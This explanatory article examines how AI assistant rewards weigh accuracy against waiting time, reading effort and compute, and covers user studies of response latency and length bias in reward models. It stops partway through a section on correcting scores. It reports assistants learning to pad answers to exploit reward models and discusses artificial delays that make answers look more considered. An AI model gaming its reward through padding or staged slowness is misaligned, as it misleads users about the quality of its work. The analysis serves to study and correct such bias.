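# Trading speed, length and thoroughness against accuracy in the rewards of AI assistants

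## What the reward has to weigh: mistakes, waiting, reading and compute

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The same model can answer a question in two lines after a couple of seconds, or work on it for minutes and return a page. The slower approach is often more accurate, but it takes more of the user's time and the provider's computing power, and at some point the extra accuracy isn't worth it. That point depends on the question and on who is asking, but developers still have to decide where to set it. They do this partly through the settings they offer in the product and partly through the reward, a number computed for each response that the model is trained to raise.

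### Where the reward comes from

A model has to learn when to stop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a Llama model trained only to continue web text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. A model fully trained as an assistant answers in two sentences and stops.

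Developers get from the first kind of model to the second in three steps. First, they train the model on questions paired with good answers, so that it learns the format. Second, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask them to choose the better one. They use a large set of these votes to train a separate reward model, which predicts how good a response to a given prompt is, as a single score. Third, the assistant writes a batch of responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The assistant picks up whatever the votes contain, including a pull towards length, since reward models tend to score longer responses higher than their content justifies. The votes record which response people preferred, but not how much the wait mattered to them.

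Mathematics and code allow a simpler reward. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a short program can check the final answer and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it isn't. Developers sample many answers to many such questions, shift the model towards the correct ones, and repeat. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released about four months later, made this kind of training famous. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes how R1 learned to write out long passages of working, backtrack and correct itself, even though the reward covered only the final answer and its format. The model learned to do this because answers that came after such passages were right more often.

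These passages consist of reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while thinking. A model that writes them before it answers is called a reasoning model. Lambert notes that heavy training of this sort tends to make responses longer, and that the extra length correlates strongly with better results.

Reasoning models made answer time a choice. With earlier assistants, the length of a reply more or less fixed how long it took. A reasoning model can spend ten seconds or ten minutes on a reply of the same length, and a correct answer scores 1 either way, so a reward for correctness alone doesn't account for time. Either the reward has to include a penalty for time, or customers have to decide how much time to allow. Providers now let customers decide through effort settings, which adjust how much the same model thinks and does. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of its developer documentation, lists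 five levels for Claude Fable 5.2, from low to max.

### Four costs inside one long response

When people call a response "longer", they may mean that the user waited longer for it, that the user has more to read, or that the provider spent more compute on it. The chance of a mistake has usually changed too, which was the reason for the extra length. Developers mostly use the token count to track all four. It is easy to measure and appears on the bill, but it is an imperfect measure of each.

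Total token count fails most visibly as a measure of how much the user has to read. In the sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens that the user never sees. The customer waits and pays for all 1,186 but reads only 162. On harder problems the hidden part can run to tens of thousands of tokens, but the visible part doesn't have to grow with it. Anthropic tells developers that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, and that they should ask for shorter ones in the prompt if they want them. Slowness and wordiness therefore need different remedies. A deduction for total tokens could easily cut useful thinking and leave a rambling reply as long as before.

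The effort of reading can also outweigh its benefit. Aperjis, Huberman and Wu (2010), in *Human Speed-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Search*, studied people collecting replies on Yahoo Answers, a site where strangers answered each other's questions. They point out that after very many replies, the next one may add too little to be worth the effort of reading it. The same presumably holds for the later paragraphs of an assistant's long reply.

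The same number of tokens can also take very different amounts of time to generate. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* advertises its GPT-5.6 Sol model on special hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. At those rates, the 1,186-token response would take under 2 seconds on the fast hardware and about 22 on the ordinary kind, though the user would have just as much to read. The total wait (the latency) doesn't fully reflect the user's experience either, because a reply that starts to appear early gives them something to read while the rest arrives. Time to first token, the wait until the answer starts to appear, can therefore matter separately.

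Providers can also shorten the wait by using more compute to run work in parallel. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6's "Ultra" setting works at about the same effort level as the "Max" setting below it, but splits the work among four subagents, which are copies of the model that run at the same time. The bill includes the tokens from all four subagents, but their running times overlap.

Conversely, a provider can save compute by making users wait longer. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but each thinking answer was generated at roughly half the speed, and some started later. The share that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

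More thinking usually makes mistakes less likely, but each increase tends to help less. The same researchers gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast Anthropic model, 1,200 synthetic decisions about laboratory samples whose best choices they could calculate exactly. Switching from no thinking to low-effort thinking cut the average loss relative to the best choice by 79%. They detected no further improvement at medium or high effort, though high effort raised the 99th-percentile response time from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds. These problems were short and artificial, and harder ones would probably keep benefiting at higher effort levels. But Anthropic also warns that max effort on Claude Fable 5.2 costs more and runs slower than the level below it, often for only a small gain.

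### The expected cost of a response

Once the four costs are separate, they can go into one sum, provided that all of them are in the same unit. Money will do:

expected cost = (chance of error × cost of a mistake) + (seconds × value of a second) + reading cost + compute cost

The cost of a mistake is the user's loss from a wrong answer, in money or its equivalent, such as an hour spent on a false lead or an order sent to the wrong address. The value of a second is what the user would pay to have the answer one second sooner. The best response has the lowest total cost, so a reward that weighed everything would be the negative of that total. In training, each sampled response is either right or wrong, so the reward would deduct the whole cost of a mistake or none of it, and the average over many samples would match the formula.

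The 0-or-1 reward for correct answers is the same formula without the terms for waiting, reading and compute. Researchers often add a single term to stand for all three. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), a paper on when to cut a model's reasoning short, scores a response as its correctness (1 or 0) minus λ times the number of tokens used, where λ is the reward a model loses for each extra token. This is convenient, but it works only to the extent that the number of tokens tracks waiting, reading and compute together, which the cases above give some reason to doubt.

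The formula implies that an assistant should keep thinking only while the expected reduction in mistakes from another second outweighs the penalty for that second. Barazandeh and colleagues trace the idea to 1991 work by Russell and Wefald on how a program should decide whether to keep computing. Aperjis and colleagues apply it to people, who they say should keep a question open only while one more reply is worth more than the expected wait for it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives developers an informal version for GPT-6.1 Terra, advising them to start at medium effort and go higher if the better quality is worth the added time and tokens.

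In an invented example, a software engineer asks an assistant why a test is failing. The assistant can give a fast response (70% correct after 3 seconds), a medium one (85% after 20 seconds) or a long one (90% after 90 seconds). A wrong answer costs the engineer $5 in wasted effort, and each second of waiting costs $0.02, or $72 an hour. For now, we assume that reading costs the same in all three cases and compute is free, so neither affects the comparison.

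| Option | Correct | Wait | Expected cost of mistakes | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 3 s | $1.50 | $0.06 | $1.56 |
| Medium | 85% | 20 s | $0.75 | $0.40 | $1.15 |
| Long | 90% | 90 s | $0.50 | $1.80 | $2.30 |

The medium answer is the best of the three for this engineer. It takes 17 seconds more than the fast answer, worth $0.34, and saves $0.75 in expected mistakes. The long answer takes another 70 seconds, worth $1.40, and saves only $0.25 more. Although it is the most accurate, it is the worst choice overall, behind even the fast answer, which is wrong 30% of the time. At $0.02 a second, a mistake would have to cost more than $28 for the long answer to be better than the medium one. Other users will put different values on their time and on mistakes.

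Adding compute back changes the totals little in this example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for the company's most capable model. This list price is only a stand-in for what the provider spends on compute. At 50 tokens a second, it comes to a quarter of a cent per second, an eighth of the cost of the engineer's waiting. The totals become $1.57, $1.20 and $2.53. For a user who starts a job and goes to lunch, waiting would cost almost nothing, and compute could easily be the larger cost.

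When accuracy improves in jumps, a stopping rule that considers only the next second can stop too early. Suppose the medium answer gets its extra 15 points from a check that finishes only in the twentieth second. The fourth through nineteenth seconds then add no accuracy, so the rule would stop at 3 seconds and give the fast answer. Aperjis and colleagues call their own one-step rule myopic for this reason. It is better to compare stopping now with stopping at the best later moment, which requires some forecast of how the chance of error will fall. That forecast should also be specific to the prompt, because the 70, 85 and 90% in the example are averages, and if the model already has the right answer after 3 seconds, the other 17 don't improve accuracy.

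Deadlines cause more trouble, because the formula subtracts the same amount for every second. With a constant penalty per second, it is safe to average accuracy and waiting time separately and combine the results, even if the slow answers happen to be the good ones, but this is not safe with a deadline. The laboratory system that Barazandeh and colleagues simulate carries out a preset action, rejecting the sample, whenever the model's answer arrives late, so a late answer adds nothing however good it is. In their illustration, a model's answers improve on the preset action by 0.2 on average and half of them arrive in time, which suggests a benefit of 0.1. But if the answers that arrive in time improve on it by 0.05 each and the late ones would have improved on it by 0.35, the system gains only 0.025. When their test with Claude Haiku 5.5 allowed 2.1 seconds, the thinking answers that came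 too late would have been worth about five times as much as the ones that arrived in time.

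## Measuring how much users mind waiting

The engineer in the example valued a second of waiting at $0.02, but that figure was invented. Developers can try to estimate the real value in four main ways. They can impose delays and ask people to rate the answers, check whether slower answers lose preference votes, watch whether users ask anything further after a slow answer, or offer a fast mode and a slow mode and see which one people choose.

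All four measures are incomplete. People who sign up for an experiment have already set the time aside, so they probably mind waiting less than they would in the middle of a working day. When people vote between two answers, a delay that holds up both can't affect which one wins. Whether people ask another question is real behaviour, but they also stop because they have what they came for.

Users' choices between modes measure the trade-off most directly. If the engineer picks the 20-second answer over the 3-second one, 15 points of accuracy are worth at least 17 seconds of waiting to her. But this inference holds only if she knows how accurate the two modes are, and most people can only guess. Someone who never touches the setting hasn't made a choice. Even so, providers have changed products because users seemed to prefer speed.

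Actual waits vary a lot. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) gives timings for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a chat window for survey experiments. With streaming, where text appears as the model writes it, the median wait for the first characters ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds across setups. In the worst setup, one reply in twenty took more than 20 seconds to start.

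### Ratings after an imposed delay

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested delays across roughly that range. Their 240 participants were American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. The study randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply. Everyone used GPT-4o, and the software held back its text until the delay was over, then released it at 25 tokens a second, so the groups differed only in time to first token. During the delay, participants saw a pulsing cursor, with no label to suggest that the model was thinking.

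About half the participants did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan for a school collaboration platform or filling in the missing middle of an article. The rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wants to leave marketing and become an artist. Everyone did three tasks and then rated the assistant's responses on scales from 1 to 7.

The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness averaged 6.19 at 2 seconds and 6.44 at 9, and the 20-second group didn't differ detectably from either. Delay had no detectable effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, on whether the responses met expectations, or on six measures of workload. With 13 scales tested, the usefulness result (p = .028) could be due to chance. The evidence for the thoughtfulness result is stronger (p = .007), but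 delay accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those ratings.

Delay also had no detectable effect on what people did. They sent about as many prompts after long waits as after short ones, and copied and pasted the assistant's text about as often. The type of task did make a difference, with people sending more prompts in creation tasks (6.20 on average) than in advice tasks (5.14).

Tan and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed a delay. About 27% of the 2-second group said yes, as did 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group. The 140 people who had noticed one then described how it affected them, and some gave more than one kind of answer:

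- 63 said that it made little or no difference.
- 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and some of them expected a better answer as a result.
- 20 suspected a technical fault, and one of them wondered whether the internet connection had dropped.
- 19 said that the wait was acceptable if the answer turned out to be good.
- 12 changed how they worked, for example by packing more into each prompt to avoid another wait. Seven of these were in the 20-second group.
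- 10 found it frustrating, distracting or stressful.
- 5, all in the 9-second group, used the time to plan or reread the instructions.

The most common reaction was indifference. But nearly a third of those who noticed the delay thought the model was using the time to think, although the same model wrote all the answers and the delay had no effect on them.

People were much less patient when they spoke to an assistant aloud. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people from a university held spoken conversations in virtual reality with nine characters, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a waiter. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, generated the characters' replies. The characters took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to start replying. In the meantime they stood still, displayed a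 loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Every participant experienced all nine combinations of delay and waiting behavior.

At the end, participants named the character they liked most and the one they liked least. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character with a 1.5-second delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with a 6.5-second delay as their least favourite. If delay had made no difference, both figures would have been around 18. The slow characters also got lower ratings for competence, the impression they left and how willing people were to talk to them again. Thinking gestures and filler words made the replies seem quicker but didn't detectably improve the other ratings, and the loading icon had no detectable effect.

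Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above 4 seconds harm the experience. Their results are consistent with that, but they tested only three delays. When the characters stood still, most of the scales showed a clear difference only between the 1.5-second and 6.5-second delays. The threshold, if there is one, could be quite far from 4 seconds.

Neither experiment varied how good the answers were, so neither can show how much accuracy people would give up to wait a second less. *QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) varied both accuracy and speed. More than 70 people read written answers, some accurate and some with serious flaws, and gave 15,174 usable ratings. The text appeared at 100, 20 or 10 tokens a second, with a pause of 3, 5 or 7 seconds at the start or partway through. Accuracy had the largest effect on people's overall impression, and output speed came second. Most people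 tolerated a 3-second pause, but pauses of 5 and 7 seconds lowered the ratings.

This ranking depends on the ranges that the researchers chose. The difference between a sound answer and a badly flawed one is large. Speed might have mattered more if the choice had been between an assistant that is right 85% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time. Speed and accuracy both clearly matter to users, but the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy they would give up for a faster answer.

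### Votes and follow-up questions

People outside experiments ask their own questions and can leave whenever they like. But the slow answers they get are often longer, and often come from stronger models or respond to harder questions, which makes the effect of waiting hard to isolate. To address this, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used delays that had little to do with what the answers said. Two of their three studies use compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models, read the answers side by side and can vote for the better one.

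In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor opened with a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the server chose at random whether to request a fresh answer or replay a stored one. The programmers wanted replays to appear gradually, as fresh answers do, but a fault in the server shortened the pauses. The median replay finished appearing in 0.3 seconds, while the median fresh answer to the same set of prompts took 4.3 seconds.

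When a visitor chose between a replay and a fresh answer, the replay won only 22% of the time. To rule out differences in the text, Chen and colleagues also examined 265 stored answers that had received votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of these votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. When explaining their votes, visitors were more likely to call the replayed text superficial or incorrect, and less likely to call it complete.

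compar:IA's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage, and it isn't clear why the opposite happened. People may assume that less work went into an answer that appears at once, or they may find text easier to follow when it unfolds at a readable pace. Contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still appearing explains only part of it, because replays also got fewer thumbs-up when both answers were replays. Most of the prompts were short and common, such as a request for the capital of France, so the size of the penalty for unusual or demanding questions is less certain.

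For answers that streamed normally, Chen and colleagues used congestion to estimate the effect of waiting, since a busy provider slows a model's answers regardless of what a particular visitor asked. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers were not detectably more likely to win votes. Scaled up to a doubling of response time, the estimated effect is a fall of about 2 percentage points in an answer's chance of winning, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 1.4. This rules out a large bonus for slowness, but not a modest penalty.

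Waiting had a clearer effect on whether people continued the conversation. About 23% of visitors asked a second question, and doubling the wait lowered this share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the loss came from the longest waits. Chen and colleagues divided the conversations into tenths by how slow the answers were for their length and model. The share of visitors who continued hardly changed across the eight fastest tenths, where median waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds. Compared with the fastest tenth, it was 0.9 points lower in the second-slowest tenth (median wait 55 seconds) and 3.6 points lower in the slowest (111 seconds).

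They found a similar effect in WildChat, a collection of logs from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. Across 4.4 million replies, roughly doubling the wait lowered the chance of another message by about one percentage point, from a base of 39%. Here, however, most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. The congestion estimates show a clear effect for later replies and for GPT-3.5 models, but not for first replies or for GPT-4-class models.

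The expected-cost formula gives every second of waiting the same penalty, and neither pattern fits this assumption well. On compar:IA, users asked almost as many follow-up questions after waiting 40 seconds as after 10, but considerably fewer after 111 seconds than after 55. In WildChat, where the median reply took only 6 seconds, the early seconds seem to have mattered most. Perhaps people who come to a site to compare models expect to wait a while and lose patience only when something seems wrong.

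It is also hard to measure how much users lose when a delay stops them from asking a follow-up question. Whether they ask again partly depends on whether the first answer settled the matter. Studying delays caused by congestion avoids much of this problem, since a busy server doesn't usually make an answer more complete. But it can't show what the missing questions were worth to the people who would have asked them.

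### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Setting | Delays each person met | Measure | Effect of longer waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Written work tasks | One | Ratings of the responses | Slightly higher at 9 s than at 2 s, no further gain at 20 s |
| Maslych and colleagues | Spoken conversation in virtual reality | Three | Ratings and ranking of the characters | Worse, most clearly at 6.5 s |
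| Guo and colleagues | Reading prepared answers | Many | Overall impression | Worse at 5 and 7 s |
| Chen and colleagues | Visitors' own questions to two models | Whatever occurred | Votes | No detectable change |
| Chen and colleagues | The same site, and everyday ChatGPT use | Whatever occurred | Whether people asked again | Fewer follow-up messages |

Speech probably explains part of the disagreement. Maslych and colleagues cite research on human conversation in which silences of more than 4 seconds suggest that communication has broken down. Someone who has typed a request for help with a memo has less reason to find a pause strange. But speech can't explain all of it, because Guo and colleagues' raters read text and still marked down 5-second pauses.

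A more important difference may be that each of Tan and colleagues' participants experienced only one length of delay. Those who waited 9 seconds for every reply had nothing to compare it with, and a third of them said they hadn't noticed a delay. In the other two experiments, participants got both fast and slow replies, so the slow ones stood out. Guo and colleagues also asked for a separate rating of responsiveness, which must have drawn attention to speed. Real users are somewhere in between, because they get used to one assistant but notice when it becomes slower or when a rival is faster.

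The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Participants can easily take a delay as a sign of care when asked whether a response was thoughtful, but the delay becomes a reason to complain when they are asked which character they liked least. The same person can believe that a slow assistant tried harder and still prefer not to wait for it.

It is easier to explain why Tan and colleagues saw no change in prompting while Chen and colleagues saw fewer follow-up questions. Tan and colleagues paid participants to finish three tasks, so participants couldn't easily leave early. Their experiment was also too small to detect an effect of the size found on compar:IA. If a typical reply was 300 tokens long, it would have taken 14 seconds in total for the 2-second group and 32 seconds for the 20-second group. On compar:IA, a difference like that is associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage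 points in follow-up questions, or 6 to 7% of the usual rate. Given how much the number of prompts varied between participants, Tan and colleagues could easily have missed any drop smaller than about 14%.

The low thoughtfulness ratings at 2 seconds and the penalty for replays may be different effects, although in both cases people thought less of the text that arrived fastest. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and kept the pace of the text constant, whereas in the replays the text no longer appeared gradually. In both studies, more time soon stopped helping. Responses after 20 seconds seemed no more thoughtful than responses after 9, and streamed answers that took unusually long received no extra votes.

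### Differences between people

An average can hide users who prefer opposite reply speeds. Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience*, had 160 people in Taiwan chat for five days with a companion chatbot that replied either almost at once or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. Average satisfaction on a 7-point scale was 4.11 with instant replies and 3.29 with delayed ones among participants aged 18 to 23, compared with 3.89 and 4.20 among those aged 56 to 81.

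Wang and Lo conclude that older adults prefer delayed responses, but the evidence for this is weaker than for their result on young adults. The older group's difference of 0.31 is only about as large as its standard error, and their intention to use the chatbot was slightly lower with the delay (4.64 against 4.73). A safer conclusion is that the young participants disliked waiting and the older ones didn't much mind. The chatbot was also unusual. It ran on an early version of GPT-3, and four characters with different personalities answered every message, so a pause may have been welcome.

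Users' reactions to a delay may also depend on their prior experience with chatbots. Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which a customer-service chatbot paused for about two seconds. The pause made people who had never used a chatbot feel more as though they were dealing with a person, which made them more inclined to use it. People who had used chatbots before reacted the opposite way, but they were used to scripted chatbots that replied almost instantly. The result might not hold for users of reasoning models, who may have learned to expect a wait. Still, Tan and colleagues' participants were all regular users of AI assistants, and they rated the 2-second responses as less thoughtful.

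There are also hints of differences between subjects. On compar:IA, slower answers won less often on science and technology, and more often on culture and the arts. Chen and colleagues made ten such comparisons, which they treat as exploratory, and the result for culture and the arts is weak enough to be chance.

### What this means for the reward

Votes alone give a reward model little information about how much users mind waiting. Voters who read two finished texts haven't waited for either. On a site like compar:IA, voters do wait, but the site shows both answers only once both models have started. A slow start by one model therefore delays both answers, and the voter can't easily tell which model caused the delay.

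The reward model's score also can't directly reflect whether a response took 5 seconds or 5 minutes, because the model usually receives only the prompt and the text of the response. Even if voters did punish slow answers, the reward model could learn this only through features of the text that correlate with slowness, such as length. But on compar:IA, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 points more often when both had taken the usual time for their length.

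The reward therefore needs a separate penalty for waiting, and developers need evidence other than votes to set it. They could use follow-up rates, provided that the delays are random or at least unrelated to the content. A developer with a live product could add small random delays for some users, or speed up replies for a random group, to see how users respond to waiting. Turning those responses into a penalty would still take some judgement.

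Developers who collect votes must also control how the answers appear. If one answer streams and the other arrives at once, the reward model will learn to prefer streamed text. Faster hardware could cause the same problem. A 300-token reply takes 0.4 seconds at the 750 tokens a second that OpenAI advertises, close to the median replay on compar:IA. Showing every answer at the same readable pace would make the votes fairer. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a slower display would also help users or only raise their opinion of the answer.

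Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of productivity tools might deliberately slow their responses, because very fast ones can seem shallow. In their experiment, seven extra seconds raised thoughtfulness ratings by a third of a point, though the model was the same. A developer who aimed only for high ratings would add the delay. At the engineer's $0.02 a second, it would cost her $0.14 per reply and prevent no mistakes. A fixed delay also makes wrong answers look as carefully considered as right ones. Trust ratings didn't rise with delay here, but Tan and colleagues still worry that novices may rely too much on slow answers. They recommend telling users when a delay is deliberate or letting them control it.

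## Separating the length users want from length that only scores well

On compar:IA, longer answers won more often. Some of those wins were probably deserved, since a longer answer can cover more of the question, but others may have gone to answers that only looked more thorough. The votes don't show which wins were which, so a reward model trained on them learns to reward both kinds of answer. A developer who then adds a penalty for time or tokens can't tell how much of it only cancels the undeserved reward for length.

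### How length gets into the score

Developers train most reward models to fit a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the votes, using any feature of the text that helps predict them. If the longer response wins most pairs, length is one such feature, and it is much easier to learn than how to check a tax calculation.

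The effect can be large. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a person would choose it. Because the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in scores in the formula, a reward model that attributed this pattern entirely to length would add 0.45 points for every 100 characters, regardless of content.

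When developers train an assistant with such a model, adding words becomes one of the easiest ways to raise the reward. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. Qwen3-4B's average response grew from 274 to 331 words. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, rated response quality at 4.24 out of 10 before training and 4.29 after. The judge's measure of unnecessary verbosity rose from 0.53 to 0.74.

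*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores of 4,000 model outputs and shows them rising with length. Singhal and colleagues documented the same bias that year in *A Long Way to Go*. Language models that judge other models also favor longer answers. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge model compares an assistant's answers with those of a reference model, and assistants could score higher by writing more. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the difference in length.

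Newer reward models are still biased by length, but some now prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a padded version of that answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). An unbiased model would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether it was concise or padded. An older model based on DeBERTa did little better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the correct answer when it was concise, and sometimes scored the incorrect answer above the padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and apparently overcorrected.

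On ordinary chat, the bias towards longer answers seems to persist. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In each pair, voters had preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the voters only 33% of the time on average, with a range of 20% to 51%. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of answers about personal values. Five chose the more verbose style more often, while Gemini-2.5-Flash leaned towards the concise one.

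The Arena figure looks worse than it is, because the researchers selected only pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer. Suppose voters rightly prefer the longer answer in 60% of all pairs, and a reward model always picks the longer one. It will agree with 60% of all votes but with none of the votes in this set. A score below 50% on this set shows that a model relies on length, but to judge whether it relies on length too much, we also need its score on pairs where the longer answer won.

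The same family of reward models can have both problems. Skywork models, which are open and widely used, were among the newer ones in the mathematics test. Yet a Skywork model agreed with only 23% of the votes in Liu and colleagues' set, and both Skywork models that Ghate and colleagues tested favored verbose answers. A single figure for a model's length bias can therefore be misleading, because the bias may depend on the kind of prompt.

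### How much of the preference is real

Some of the best evidence on what people want comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. About 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues had 530 of them compare four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was Meta's standard model, and another received a description of the user with each prompt. The other two had extra training on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's ratings together and one with an adjustment for each person.

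The 1.57 figure comes from the first answers in these conversations. Over whole conversations, each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.15 times the odds of ranking first, but cause and effect are harder to separate there, because people may like a model because it writes more, or may keep talking to a model because they like it. First answers avoid this problem, since the model writes them before the person has reacted. But their lengths weren't randomized, and the models that wrote more also differed in other ways.

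Length explained a good part of the differences in how well the models did. The two with extra training averaged 355 characters in their first answers, the standard model 306 and the one with user descriptions 262. Once Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the model trained on pooled ratings lost much of its lead over the standard model, and the one with user descriptions was no longer significantly less likely to come first. Only the model adjusted for each person kept a significant lead on all three measures.

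This adjustment doesn't show how much of the effect was undeserved. Useful detail takes words, so adjusting for length removes the credit for detail along with the credit for padding. These participants valued detail. Among answers of equal length, a one-point increase in specificity on a ten-point scale was associated with 4.88 more rating points out of 100. This was the strongest effect among the four traits Kirk and colleagues measured, followed by sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) at 2.25 points.

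Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who also studied waiting on compar:IA, analysed the original PRISM ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They compared 29,347 answers with others to the same prompt, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and its position on the screen. Of twelve text features, length had the strongest link with ratings. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher out of 100, compared with 3.69 points for the same increase in relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. Length was still linked to higher ratings, but less strongly (1.84 points), which could reflect either the stricter comparison or the later stage of the conversation.

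Both studies concern very short answers. The PRISM models had instructions to stay under 50 words, and the median answer that Chen and colleagues analysed was 57 words. The first answers in the 2025 experiment averaged no more than about 60. A preference for 80 words over 50 is weak evidence of whether people would prefer three pages to one.

People also differ in how much they favor longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimate that when length rises by one standard deviation, the average participant's rating rises by 0.23 standard deviations, but this weight varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people would rate longer answers lower.

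Those people are hard to identify from their ratings. Participants typically had six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of the conversations, the two sets of estimates hardly agreed, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.05 across the twelve features.

Asking people works better, but only if the question is concrete. Participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety before the conversations. Their relative priorities gave no detectable information about how much they rewarded length, but their written feedback did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. By the fitted estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length 6.16 points less weight than someone who never raised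 the subject, which would be enough to cancel the average preference.

Chen and colleagues detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%. Their rules missed most of the indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher, and the cap on length must have increased the demand for longer answers. The feedback also did little to predict individual choices. Adding it to a model of everyone's ratings raised the share of pairs predicted correctly by 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. The feedback seems more useful for sorting people into broad groups than for giving each person their own reward.

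A reward model may fail to apply a preference that the user has stated. Ghate and colleagues tested this with 288 invented user profiles. Each combined values drawn from a real survey with four style preferences, including one for verbose or concise answers. Each reward model received a profile and two answers, and had to choose the answer that suited the user. With the full profile, which had about 200 statements about values and four about style, even the best model was right no more than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%.

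The second figure partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly under those conditions. Accuracy there was about the same for verbosity preferences as for the other styles, except warmth, where it was about 3 points lower. A plain request for a short answer is therefore likely to affect the score, but the same request in the middle of a long profile could easily have no effect. That matters for assistants that store information about a user as a long list of notes.

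### Four ways to correct the score

The simplest correction changes the preference data that the reward model learns from. Suppose that the preferred response is 40 to 50 tokens longer than the other in 300 pairs, and 40 to 50 tokens shorter in 200 pairs. The developer discards 100 of the first group and balances every other size of gap the same way, so that length alone no longer predicts which response is preferred. The developer can also add pairs. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* describes training on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. These give the reward model direct examples in which padding doesn't make a response better.

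A developer can also keep all the votes and split the score in two. A reward model normally ends in one small layer, called a head, which turns the model's internal representation of a response into a number. A method called ODIN uses two heads and discards one of them, the length head, before training the assistant. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, use a similar design and add this penalty while the reward model trains:

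penalty = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

The penalty is smallest when the length score follows length closely and the quality score doesn't follow it at all. The two heads together still have to predict the votes, so the part of the votes that length explains should end up in the length score.

The third approach leaves a finished reward model as it is and subtracts the part of the score that length predicts:

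corrected score = score − score expected at that length

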